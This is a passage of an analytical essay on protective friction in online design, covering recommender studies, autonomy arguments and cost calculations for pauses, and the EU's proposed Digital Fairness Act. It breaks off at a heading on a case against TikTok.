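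Some findings fit less well. Celebrity entertainment gained less than games did, although the campaign had promoted celebrities. People also became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category, related or not. Luo and colleagues think the system had become better at picking videos within each category, but they can't rule out that friendly messages from celebrities made people fonder of the platform as a whole.

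The researchers also expected the largest effect among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system had the most to learn about them. The share of such content rose most in those groups, by 1.1% and 1.7%, but the differences between groups were too small to rule out chance. The evidence that the recommender was learning therefore rests mainly on the persistence of the effect and on which categories gained.

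The experiment had no group that saw the same celebrities talking about something else, and none that saw a plain reminder without a celebrity. The reminder may have sent some people to bed while the celebrities' appeal kept more people awake.

### How far this applies to a real delay

The campaign's clips appeared among the other videos, and viewers could swipe past them to the next video as usual, so the campaign did not delay anyone. The platform called the clips reminders, but its recommender handled them like any other video featuring a popular person. The result is therefore not evidence that pauses backfire.

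This applies most directly to other reminders that platforms deliver as videos. TikTok sends users videos that encourage them to take a break. According to ABC News, a TikTok executive internally described these as useful talking points but "not altogether effective". A platform could avoid much of the problem by excluding responses to such videos from its recommender's training data.

A blank screen that pauses the feed for a minute gives the recommender no celebrity to learn about, but the platform would still record who left, who stayed and what they watched next. If it trained the recommender on those records, the system might learn which videos keep people watching right after a pause and rank them first at that moment. Luo and colleagues name interface changes as a question for future research, so this is conjecture.

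Friction that runs on the phone, such as one sec, gives the platform less data, because the platform sees only that a person opens its app less often. If the lost visits are the absent-minded ones, the remaining data could better reflect what the person wants.

Luo and colleagues' result also implies that a trial of any pause needs to measure total use and continue for weeks after the intervention, so that the recommender has time to respond. A count of how many people closed the app when the reminder appeared would have missed the extra viewing that followed.

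### Other ways to neutralise friction

A platform can weaken a pause without anyone intending to. Suppose a team tests six versions of a break reminder, which cut daily use by 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 9% and 14%. If the team must redesign any version that cuts use by more than 3%, only the three weakest remain, even if its members want a reminder that helps. The threshold that Kentucky attributes to TikTok was 10%, which would have allowed all but the strongest of the six. An outsider who checked only whether a reminder existed would not notice whether it was weak or strong.

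Advertising during a wait can undo the wait's effect, as in the hammock example. Notifications from a blocked app can do the same to a time limit. Someone 15 minutes into a 20-minute wait has probably lost interest, but a notification that a friend has posted a video can revive it. A tool that blocks an app should therefore block its notifications too, and a shop that holds an order overnight should stop advertising that item to the buyer until they have decided.

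Sellers can also time an offer for the moment when a limit ends. A daily limit resets at a predictable hour, so a discount can arrive a minute later, when the person is free to spend again. The platform in Luo and colleagues' study already uses the time of day to score videos. A system that chose when to send notifications in the same way could learn from past responses that a certain person returns just after midnight, without anyone programming it to target that moment.

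All these tactics depend on the platform knowing about the pause or controlling it. A limit that the phone or the bank enforces is harder to weaken, because the company that runs it doesn't lose money when people stop scrolling or buying.

### Changing what the recommender optimises

The alternative to pauses is to change what people see while leaving them free to scroll. Moehring and colleagues recommend aiming for long-term user value, and Kleinberg and colleagues use a model to show why behaviour alone is a poor guide to it. A platform could ask some users whether a video was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add the prediction to its ranking score.

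The figures below are invented. Each video's score is the sum of the predictions that the platform chooses to count.

| Video | Chance of finishing it | Chance of calling it worth the time | Score on finishing alone | Score on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A street prank | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| How to fix a dripping tap | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

A recommender that counts only finished videos ranks the prank first. Adding the survey answer moves the repair to first place, without making anyone wait or press an extra button. The platform also has less reason to work around this remedy, because it no longer judges videos only by whether they keep people watching.

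Collecting enough answers is difficult, however. In Zheng and Choe's study, models trained on a person's own answers best predicted whether that person thought they should stop, and other people's answers added nothing useful. If this holds more widely, a platform would have to question each user fairly often. Zheng and Choe paid participants an average of $26 for their surveys, and most people would not answer that many surveys for free.

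It also isn't clear which answer should count. The people whom Zheng and Choe excluded wanted to use their phones less, but repeatedly answered in the survey that they should continue. They might have given a third answer if asked at the end of the evening. People may also overstate how much they want worthy things, as the unwatched copy of *Lawrence of Arabia* suggests. Allcott and colleagues instead propose testing whether people would choose in advance to have a feature. By that test, autoplay is harmful if people would switch it off for next week, even if they use it every night.

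Outsiders can see a pause in a feed, but they cannot see how much weight a scoring formula gives each signal. A platform could announce that it now considers users' stated preferences, yet give those preferences so little weight that the feed hardly changes. It could also test different weights until viewing time recovered, just as it could test different versions of a reminder.

The two remedies suit different causes of overuse:

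| What goes wrong | What a pause or limit does | What a changed objective does |
|---|---|---|
| A person opens the app out of habit | Gives them a chance to leave | Little at first, because the tap comes before the feed |
| The feed fills up with gripping videos they don't value | Helps them get away from it | Replaces those videos |
| They value the videos but watch them at 3 a.m. | Ends the session | Little, unless the survey asks about the time as well as the video |
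| The feed shows a tempting product they will regret | Gives the urge time to fade | Shows fewer such products, if the platform learns which purchases people regret |

The sleep-reminder campaign belongs in the third row. The recommender apparently became better at finding videos people wanted to watch, and they watched more when they should have been asleep. Asking whether each video was good would not have prevented that.

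A platform could compare the remedies by randomly giving users a pause, a changed ranking, both or neither for at least two months. The combination might do better than either alone, because a pause also produces information that the changed ranking needs. Someone who taps on a video, waits and then decides against it has given a considered answer without filling in a survey, and a buyer who cancels an order after an overnight hold gives an equally useful signal about the product. But a platform that cared only about engagement could use the same records to identify which videos and products people still want after a pause, and which people never leave at one.

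## Does friction protect autonomy or override it?

When people want one thing while scrolling and another the next morning, a pause gives more weight to what they want the next morning. Defenders of protective friction think this helps people govern themselves. Critics think it lets a designer or legislature do the governing. The defence rests on four premises:

1. People who choose in engineered haste often choose something they would not endorse on reflection.
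2. A pause makes them more likely to reflect.
3. A pause leaves every option open.
4. A pause costs little to people who do not need it.

If all four claims hold, a pause helps some people choose for themselves and takes almost nothing from the rest. But all four need qualifying, and the claims about options and costs are false for some buyers.

### What counts as a person's own choice

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* explains how people can act against their own will when nobody is forcing them. People have desires, such as wanting a drug, and also desires about their desires. A second-order volition, in Frankfurt's terms, is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug anyway, "a force other than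 his own" moves him (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). For Frankfurt, people have free will when they have the will they want to have. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts this addict with a "wanton" one, who has the same conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts on.

Suppose several people buy the same boots at midnight in the same hurry. One has resolved to stop buying boots and wants to keep that resolution, so a pause helps her. Another is happy to be someone who buys boots on a whim, and a pause only delays him. Many impulse buyers probably have no view either way, so it would be misleading to say that their purchases depart from what they endorse. A pause gives them a chance to form a view. This is a weaker claim than the premise that impulse purchases depart from what buyers endorse, but it is easier to defend.

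When haste is engineered, a designer is also involved. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement, and coercion takes away their acceptable options. One of their cases is a leaked 2017 Facebook document. According to an Australian newspaper, it described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook called the report misleading and said the tools were not for targeting advertisements.

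A modest standard of autonomy doesn't require people to reflect on every step they take, only to be able to give a rough account of their reasons and stand by it if asked. A purchase that takes four seconds can meet this standard. Hidden influence threatens autonomy because, for example, a teenager who doesn't know an advertisement was timed for a low moment can't take the timing into account.

This covers less of online shopping than it first seems to. A one-click button is visible, and everyone who uses it knows what it does. A countdown clock is visible too, though it may hide that the deadline is false. Other writers deny that manipulation has to be hidden, including Klenk (2021), whose *(Online) manipulation* is subtitled "sometimes hidden, always careless".

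Exploitation is a broader idea. Brenncke (2023) argues in *A Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law* that a firm exploits a consumer when it takes advantage of a characteristic such as a behavioural bias, gains from doing so, and wrongs the consumer. The firm wrongs the consumer by undermining their ability to make reflective decisions, even if it hides nothing and does not intend the effect. For example, a hotel site might advertise a room at €120 and add compulsory cleaning and internet fees at the end of a long booking process. Customers may stay fixed on the first price and finish a booking they would not have started at the full price.

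Brenncke argues that a customer's bias is not enough to make a sale exploitative, because everyone has biases and a large share of daily transactions would then qualify. A false countdown clock probably counts as exploitation, and an honest photograph of a handsome jacket does not. Many cases in between are harder to classify, such as a recommender that has learned to show the jacket at eleven at night, when this customer buys most.

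Susser and colleagues' account also limits what defenders of friction may do. They hold that manipulation can serve a person's interests and still undermine autonomy. If a shop secretly slowed its checkout at midnight for customers it judged to be impulsive, it would be manipulating them, even if they were all glad of the delay the next day. If the shop openly explained the delay, it would not be manipulating them.

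### Why trust the calm self?

A more basic objection is that nobody has shown why a person's calm judgement should outrank their excited one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this method treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and assumes without argument that the inner agent speaks for the whole person.

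In Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment, office workers chose different snacks for the following week depending on whether they were hungry when they ordered. Hunger at that moment was not a good reason to choose differently, so something went wrong, but the experiment doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the right choice.

Infante and colleagues also describe an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. The median valuation was $3.12 among students choosing between receiving a mug and receiving money, and $7.12 among students who were given a mug and asked what they would sell it for. This matters for cooling-off periods because a waiting period has buyers decide before delivery, while a withdrawal right lets them decide after it. If the mug cost $5, a typical student who had to confirm the order before delivery would let it lapse, while a typical student who already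 had the mug would keep it. Both would have had time to think, so the two policies could produce opposite "considered" judgements.

Some economic models divide a person into a Planner, who thinks ahead, and a Doer, who acts in the moment. Sugden (2018), in *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, instead defines a continuing person as all of her Doers taken together over time, and argues that competitive markets give them every opportunity for voluntary exchange that they collectively want to use. On a natural reading, a market that lets her buy a coat at midnight and return it on Thursday has served her well both times, and her Planner has no authority to stop the sale.

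One reply is that some choices are mistakes whether we side with the calm self or the impulsive one. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake if confusing tariffs lead it to pay more than it needs to for identical energy. A shopper makes much the same kind of mistake if she buys a jacket because she has forgotten the similar one in her wardrobe, or because she believes a false claim that only two are left.

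Considered preferences may also make sense without an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. If someone wants to save for a holiday, believes she can't afford both the holiday and a coat, and buys the coat anyway, her attitudes conflict even if she has no calmer inner self. But consistency alone doesn't settle what she should give up, since she could also restore it by abandoning the holiday.

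The most persuasive reply is that people restrict themselves, as most participants in Allcott and colleagues' screen-time experiment did, though this defends only the friction that people choose. A view that gives every moment equal standing has to explain why setting a limit on Tuesday should count for less than wanting to break it on Wednesday.

A pause can give both the excited and the calm self a say without assuming that the calm self is right. The balance between them depends on what happens if the buyer does nothing. If the order lapses unless the buyer confirms it, the calm self has a veto. If it goes through unless the buyer cancels, the excited self's decision stands by default. Someone who takes Sugden's objection seriously should find the cancellation version easier to accept, though it probably prevents fewer regrets.

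### Whether a pause brings reflection

The experiments support the second premise only for some pauses. People reconsidered when they knew what they were choosing and had an hour to think, or when they had to write down their reasons. A page that closed by itself after ten seconds made no difference, and forced breaks in gambling could increase craving.

Frischmann and Benesch argue more broadly that people develop their tastes, beliefs and capacity for reflection by stopping to think, and would gradually become less able to do so if every occasion to stop were removed. Their main example is the "I agree" button on online contracts. Reading the terms would be a waste of time, so people rationally click without reading, and eventually do so automatically. A ten-second delay would hardly help, since nobody can read twenty pages in ten seconds. They suggest showing the most important terms and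 asking a question to test whether the user understands them. They also mention a proposal that courts should refuse to enforce automatic contracts unless there is evidence that the consumer deliberated.

The claim that frictionless design makes people worse at reflecting in the long term is plausible but very hard to test, since a test would take years. Frischmann and Benesch add that deliberating about everything can be debilitating, and that people then fall back on defaults set by someone else.

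A prompt to reflect can distort judgement too. Infante and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman's remark that nothing in life is as important as it seems while you are thinking about it. Asking shoppers "Is this coat worth £90?" makes them think about the money, just as the product photograph made them think about the coat. A fairer screen might show the price, the returns deadline and what the person bought last month, and let them weigh these for themselves.

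Reflection can support autonomy even if it doesn't lead to a better purchase. Brenncke points out that European consumer law protects people's ability to make an informed decision, not the quality of the decision, and that autonomy includes the freedom to make mistakes. A shopper who waits overnight, thinks it over and buys an impractical hat has exercised her autonomy as much as one who decides against it. Someone who gives up on the hat because the form was annoying has not reflected at all. A day later, a trial could ask both buyers and non-buyers whether they can explain what they did and would stand by it.

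### Offers that expire and needs that can't wait

A pause usually does not forbid anything. Frischmann and Benesch report a distinction that the law professor Mark Lemley draws between two kinds of friction. Some friction, such as an age check at a bar, slows everyone to enforce a ban. Other friction delays people so that they reflect, and is not meant to stop considered decisions. Such a delay can still stop them, however, if the option disappears during the wait.

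Suppose a shop has cut a £120 coat to £90 until one in the morning. A buyer who tries to order at midnight but must wait a day loses the £30 discount, even if she was sure she wanted the coat. If she can afford only the sale price, she can't buy it at all. In Susser and colleagues' terms, the delay begins to resemble coercion, which works by closing off acceptable options, but it is not manipulation, because nothing is hidden.

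A rule could require the shop to honour the price for anyone who ordered in time. Buyers would then lose only time by waiting, and a countdown clock would put less pressure on them, because ordering before the deadline would no longer commit them. The rule would also turn an order into a free reservation, so people would place more orders. This works well for coats but badly for anything scarce. If a venue holds 100 concert tickets for a day and three in ten buyers drop out, 30 tickets return to sale a day late. That is a nuisance if the concert is next month, but if it is tonight, 30 seats stay empty. Sellers also cannot easily freeze the price of shares or cryptocurrency.

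Urgent needs are a more serious problem. A parent may run out of infant formula at night, and a traveller may need a ticket for a train at six the next morning. A law could exempt food, medicine and transport, but other purchases can be urgent too, such as a coat for someone whose only coat was stolen that evening.

Buyers could instead declare an urgent need. An "I need this now" button would also let excited shoppers through, since almost everything feels urgent in a hot state. Asking for a one-line reason would be better, because writing one takes a little reflection and comes close to Susser and colleagues' test that autonomous people can give some account of why they acted. Some people would type nonsense and continue, but they would have had the chance to think. The shop should not keep the reasons, because an advertiser could use them to learn what each customer finds hard to resist.

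### What a pause costs, and to whom

In 2003, the behavioural economist Colin Camerer and colleagues used the term asymmetric paternalism for rules that greatly help people who would otherwise make mistakes and place little or no burden on everyone else. Infante and colleagues list this work among the arguments for steering people towards better choices. The test is attractive because it does not require most people to be irrational, but applying it requires estimating both the benefit to people who would make mistakes and the burden on everyone else.

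Suppose that a confirmation step slows 1,000 purchases by 30 seconds each. That takes 30,000 seconds, or about 8.3 hours. If the step prevents 20 purchases that buyers would have regretted, and each would have cost its buyer £15, it saves £300. The step therefore pays for itself when an hour of the buyers' time is worth less than £36. In general, if a step takes $s$ seconds and prevents a regretted purchase worth $L$ in a share $r$ of orders, the break-even value of an hour is

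$$\frac{3600 \times r \times L}{s}$$

At £12 an hour, the delay costs the 1,000 buyers £100 in total, or 10p each, and they gain £200 overall. Small changes in the assumptions can alter this considerably:

| Change to the example | Break-even value of an hour |
|---|---|
| None | £36.00 |
| The step prevents only 5 regretted purchases | £9.00 |
| Each regretted purchase would have cost £3 | £7.20 |
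| 50 of the buyers need five minutes instead of 30 seconds | £24.83 |
| 10 other buyers give up on a purchase that would have left them £8 better off | £26.40 |
| The step appears on only 200 orders and prevents 15 regretted purchases | £135.00 |

When items are cheap or regret is rare, the step isn't worth most people's time. Limiting it to the kinds of orders people most often regret helps far more than making it a few seconds shorter. The calculation also treats regretted purchases as mistakes, which assumes that the later self is right, and Sugden rejects that assumption. Including the ten lost purchases partly corrects for this, but a shop could find them only by surveying people who did not buy.

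Averages also hide who bears the burden of friction. Frischmann and Benesch note that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots, can burden people with visual or cognitive disabilities more than others and sometimes shut them out completely. Friction at checkout carries a similar risk. Retyping a card number takes much longer with a tremor or a screen reader, and a timed page may close before a slow reader has finished it. Someone who cannot complete the step cannot make the purchase. Fingerprint payment would not be a full substitute, because it is so quick that it removes the pause. A short wait with a spoken summary of the order would be fairer than making people retype a card number.

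Frischmann and Benesch quote Tarleton Gillespie's observation that speed bumps jolt drivers who can't afford good shock absorbers the hardest. Waiting periods at the checkout are similarly hard on people with little free time. A night-shift worker may miss a confirmation window that opens at nine in the morning, and a carer who shops in ten spare minutes on a bus may not get another ten the next day. An order that goes through unless the buyer cancels suits both of them better than one that lapses unless the buyer confirms it.

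A frequent buyer who places 300 orders a year would spend two and a half hours on a 30-second step. At £12 an hour, that time is worth £30, so the step has to prevent two £15 regrets a year to break even. That might be realistic for someone buying clothes, but not for a childminder reordering nappies and paint. Frequent buyers are also the most likely to stop noticing the step. Exempting repeat purchases of the same item would remove much of this burden and lose little protection, since someone buying the same dishwasher tablets for the fifth time has presumably made up their mind.

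### Chosen, default and imposed friction

Friction is easiest to justify when people choose it. A person who sets a spending limit is acting on what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. The limit doesn't affect people who don't want one, so it easily passes the test of asymmetric paternalism. But people who have never thought about their spending won't set a limit, and some people who set one will switch it off when it gets in the way.

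Turning a pause on by default reaches more people and still lets them turn it off. But defaults work partly because people stick with whatever is already in place, often without thinking. Brenncke treats a pre-ticked box for travel insurance as exploitative for this reason, and a pause that stays on because nobody finds the setting looks similar. Exploitation has to benefit the exploiter, however, and a shop that adds a hold by default normally loses sales. The hold may still be paternalistic, because its designer relies on people's inertia to get a result.

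Defenders of nudges often reply that some default is unavoidable. In Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's standard example, a cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the counter, and the position affects what people take, so its director may as well help customers to be "better off, as judged by themselves". A checkout also has to have some speed, and one-click ordering is no more natural than a two-page form. Sugden (2008) contests the move to paternalism in *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism*. A shop must pick some speed, but it doesn't follow that it should pick the one its designers think is good for customers. It could ask customers on their first visit which speed they want and use that.

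Imposed friction needs the strongest justification, because it also binds people who have considered the matter and disagree. The European ban on inferring consent to extra payments from pre-ticked boxes is a precedent. It applies even when the box is obvious and the customer has thought about it, because legislators have assumed that such boxes generally bypass reflection. Brenncke adds that a finding of exploitation doesn't settle whether the law should intervene. Legislators must also weigh the size of the harm, the firm's freedom to do business, and any benefit the customer gets from the deal. Under the ban, careful buyers only have to tick a box themselves, whereas a compulsory overnight wait delays them by a day.

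Frischmann and Benesch also share the law professor Ryan Calo's concern that a government that imposes friction as a substitute for law may deny citizens the processes that come with law. For example, people can read and contest a ban on sales after midnight, but they would have much less to object to if officials arranged for websites to be tiresome to use after midnight.

### Two shoppers at midnight

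Priya and Tom are each about to pay £90 for the same model of coat at midnight, an hour before the discount ends. Priya has planned the purchase for weeks, measured her old coat and saved up, while Tom first saw the coat a minute ago.

| Friction | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen:** a daily spending limit that takes a day to raise | Raises the limit in advance, or never set one | Has to wait if he set a limit, and otherwise buys at once |
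| **Default:** an overnight hold that buyers can turn off a day ahead | Buys at once if she knew about the hold and turned it off | Has to wait unless he turned it off earlier |
| **Imposed:** an overnight hold on every order | Has to wait, and loses the discount unless the shop must honour it | Has to wait on the same terms |

The hold with an off switch best distinguishes Priya from Tom, because she planned ahead and he did not. This depends on the switch taking a day to work. An instant switch would be convenient for Priya if she had forgotten about the hold, but Tom could use it just as easily. A thirty-second step would barely inconvenience Priya, but it would help Tom only if he used the time to think.

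A more precise rule would start the waiting period when a person first opens the product page. Priya's wait would have ended weeks ago, and Tom's would have just begun. But a shop can't tell from its records when someone began to want a coat, so a buyer who had studied it in a shop window would look as impulsive as Tom. The rule would also favour customers who allow tracking, since those who stayed logged out would wait longer. And sellers could evade it by getting people to open the page early, so that the wait had expired by the time the discount began.

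Priya's case is also less simple than it looks. She may have seen retargeted advertisements for the coat during those weeks, so the recommender could have shaped her settled wish more than it shaped Tom's sudden one. If the advertisers hid what they were doing and exploited a weakness, Susser and colleagues would count the influence as manipulative even if she would have bought the coat anyway, because they place the wrong in the interference with her decision-making, not in its result. A pause at the checkout cannot repair that interference, because she has already reflected by then.

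### Whose burden is it?

Priya's case supports the complaint that friction makes users carry a burden that belongs to firms. A shop hurries people with a false deadline, and the remedy makes them retype their card numbers. Susser and colleagues conclude that individuals who don't know how firms use their data "simply cannot be left alone" to protect themselves, and that regulation should begin with the few powerful companies that control the tools. Brenncke's theory also supports the complaint, because if exploitation is a wrong that the firm commits, delaying the customer does not correct it.

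The cost calculation strengthens the complaint. If 12 of the 20 regretted purchases in the example came from a false countdown clock, a rule against false clocks would prevent those 12 without taking anyone's time. The confirmation step would then have only eight left to prevent, worth £120, and its break-even value would fall from £36 an hour to £14.40. If a regulator removes the pressure first, the step may no longer be worth adding.

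Firms don't cause every regret, though. The eight remaining buyers saw an honest offer, wanted the item and later wished they hadn't bought it. A rule about the firm's conduct wouldn't help them unless it also banned attractive products. Friction suits these cases better, particularly for large purchases that are hard to reverse. The firm could still bear some of the burden if it had to honour the price during a hold and make the step usable for people with disabilities, but it is harder to spare the buyer the 30 seconds the step takes.

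Leaving the choice of friction entirely to firms is also risky. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the app sometimes asked, "Are you sure you want to go offline?" and told them that demand was high or that they were $10 short of an arbitrary earnings total. This confirmation step makes drivers stop and think, but it encourages them to consider working longer. Frischmann and Benesch observe that companies decide in private which measures to try and don't publish studies of the effects.

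Towns decide on speed bumps more openly. Frischmann and Benesch describe a Pennsylvania handbook under which a town should consider slowing traffic on grounds of speeding only if more than 15% of drivers exceed the limit by more than 10 miles an hour. The handbook also calls for the neighbourhood to have a say. A regulator could treat checkouts similarly by requiring large shops to survey buyers a month after purchase, and allowing a compulsory pause only for kinds of order that buyers often regret. Firms would then pay for the evidence, and people making routine purchases such as dishwasher tablets would not have to wait while it was collected.

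## What the law requires, including when AI agents buy

Lawmakers can forbid friction that traps customers, require friction that protects them, or restrict design features that hurry people. The European Union is considering proposals that would do all three, and related rules already exist there and elsewhere.

| What the law does | Already in place | Proposed for the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids harmful friction | The FTC's order on cancelling Amazon Prime | A blacklist that includes deliberately complicated ways to refuse |
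| Requires protective friction | Britain's 24-hour wait for new crypto customers | Active acceptance before a free trial becomes paid |
| Restricts features that speed people up | A duty on the largest platforms in the EU to reduce risks from their design | An off switch for autoplay and uninterrupted scrolling, and a ban on such features for children |

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, have yet to take positions and can change the text. The rules would apply 12 months after entry into force. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) calls this period short because firms would have to redesign interfaces across the consumer internet.

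The Act would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Each member state turns a directive into its own national law, whereas a regulation like the new Act applies directly in all of them. The change matters because the Commission wants to pursue some large cross-border cases itself and can enforce only rules that apply directly. It could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), says the change is also needed because the 2005 rules predate the attention economy, subscription-based digital services and in-app purchases.

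The Act would also treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so consumer law could protect someone who scrolls for three hours and buys nothing. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, consider this a useful clarification of existing law. They also call the Act's title a misnomer, because the Act would cover unfair practices in physical shops too.

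According to *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, the Commission's impact assessment estimates the benefit to consumers at €13.7 billion a year, including the value of their time, and businesses' recurring compliance costs at €678 million a year. The benefit is about 20 times the recurring cost, but both figures cover the whole package, so they can't be used to judge whether any one measure, such as the off switch, is worth having or is better than a stricter alternative.

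### Deceptive interfaces

Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an existing EU law on online intermediaries, has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. Article 10 would also apply to a shoe shop that sells its own stock on its own website, which the DSA's ban doesn't cover because the shop isn't an online platform.

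A blacklist would name ten practices that are always unfair, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, gave the example of a shop that falsely claims to have only five items left (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). A regulator would have to show only that the shop had used a listed practice, not that the practice was unfair in the circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), welcomes the list for this reason in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She argues that existing law often prohibited these designs already but did not stop them from spreading.

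The Commission could add practices to the list through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers that Parliament and the Council have given it. Sibony and colleagues support this but would extend the power to the whole blacklist, including the part on offline practices. A likely legal objection is that under the EU treaties only the legislature can decide the essential elements of a law, and a new outright ban may be one of them.

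Firms that use protective friction might also worry about Article 10, because an overnight hold changes what people buy and could count as distortion. Under the 2005 directive, a practice distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The Commission says it is keeping the substance of that directive. On this reading, a hold that the shop explains openly should be safe, since it gives the buyer more time to make an informed decision. A shop that asked three times whether the customer really wanted the coat would be at greater risk of breaching Article 10.

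### Free trials and game currencies

Article 20 would require businesses to remind customers before a free trial ends and get their active acceptance before starting to charge them. *EU proposal would require consent* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes two designs for a 14-day trial. One takes a card number on the first day and charges the card automatically when the trial ends. The other stops the paid features until the customer has looked at the price and chosen to continue. Only the second gives the customer a decision to make when charges would begin.

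Suppose 1,000 people take the trial, 300 want to keep the service, and 200 don't want it but forget to cancel. With automatic charging, 500 people pay, and two in five of them don't want the service. With active acceptance, the 200 pay nothing. Some of the 300 will miss the reminder and lose access, but they will notice the next time they open the service and can accept then. With automatic charging, the 200 may not notice a small monthly charge for a year. Customers have also had two weeks to use the product, so they know more about what they are accepting than they do at most confirmation steps.

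Article 14, on purchases in games, would require traders to show the real-money value of anything priced in a virtual currency that players buy. If 1,000 gems cost €10, extra lives priced at 300 gems would also have to show €3. This adds no delay. It would help players who have lost track of what gems cost, but it would do less for those who know the price and are desperate to finish the level. In products aimed at minors, or that the trader knows minors use, virtual currencies would be turned off for minors until a parent approved.

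### The off switch

Article 17 covers features that can encourage excessive or compulsive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks, which count how many days in a row someone has used an app and reset when they miss one. It also covers certain AI interactions, such as a chatbot simulating a human relationship to keep the user talking. Adults would get a control to turn these features off. The Commission could add features by delegated act.

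The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly because the change might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Virkkunen gave a similar reason when reporters asked why adults would not get the protection planned for children. She accepted that addictive design can harm adults but said many like these features, such as streaks for exercise or language learning. She said people should have the choice, and that the option to turn a feature off must be "very visible".

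Several critics want the default reversed, so that users opt in to addictive features. Katarina Barley, a social democratic member of the European Parliament, says it isn't enough to shift responsibility onto users. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak warns of a "historic mistake" and expects a new kind of cookie banner, with people having to accept or refuse addictive features whenever they visit a site. She notes that the technology companies had asked for exactly this approach. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries about cookie banners, and fears that irritation with badly designed controls will be used to argue for weakening the law. She cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that consumers opt in. That figure is weak evidence of public opinion, because people choose whether to answer consultations and it leaves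 out respondents who opposed action.

Virkkunen's argument is stronger for streaks than for scrolling. Someone learning Spanish may well have chosen to keep a streak because it brings them back to their lessons, but few people choose an endless feed because they want to scroll for longer. The Commission could have set different defaults for streaks and endless feeds.

The choice of default depends on how many people leave it alone and on what a wrong default costs them. Take 1,000 users, of whom 600 like autoplay and 400 would rather be without it, and assume that one person in ten ever changes a setting:

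| | Autoplay on, with an off switch | Autoplay off, with an on switch |
|---|---|---|
| People left with the wrong setting | 360 who don't want autoplay | 540 who would like it |
| Cost to each, per day | 20 minutes of unplanned viewing | 1 minute of tapping |
| Total cost per day | 7,200 minutes | 540 minutes |

Counting people supports the Commission's choice, while counting minutes supports its critics. The result depends on the invented losses, which might favour the other choice for a streak that gets people to exercise. The assumption that one in ten people changes either setting also favours the off switch, because a company that earns money from autoplay has a strong reason to tell people how to turn it on and little reason to tell them how to turn it off.

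An off switch that people can reverse instantly is a weak limit, since somebody who turns off autoplay on Sunday afternoon can turn it back on at midnight. A single phone setting for all apps would at least spare people the repeated choices that van Sparrentak fears. In Farronato and colleagues' model, a single browser setting similarly did better than separate cookie banners.

Domínguez de Olazábal also asks how Article 17 would fit with the rest of the Act. Some addictive features might be unlawful under Article 10 even if users can turn them off, and she doesn't want companies to use the off switch as a defence. According to Sibony and colleagues, Article 29 would separately ban any conduct or interface design that undermines the new duties, so companies could not hide the switch.

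### Children and tired adults

In September 2026, the Commission proposed another law, the KIDS Act, which would ban these features for children instead of giving them a switch. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create legal duties.

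Rules that apply only to children require companies to know who is a child. EDRi objects that this will spread age checks. When a practice harms everyone, it would prefer a ban that covers all users. This problem arose in France, where parliament voted in July 2026 to bar under-15s from social media. The Constitutional Council blocked the law over freedom of expression, privacy and the way it would verify ages.

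Adults can be vulnerable too. The 2005 directive gives extra protection to consumers who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. The new text adds misfortunes or circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's situation. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer such states and adapt to them. Being tired late at night would probably not be grave enough to count, though many impulse purchases happen then.

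The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that Article 12, on targeted advertising, contains no such ban. It covers only advertising based on profiles of people the trader knows to be minors, or on sensitive data such as health. Article 12 would not cover a recommender that has learned when a particular adult is most likely to give in, although Article 10 or the general ban on unfair practices might.

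### The case against TikTok

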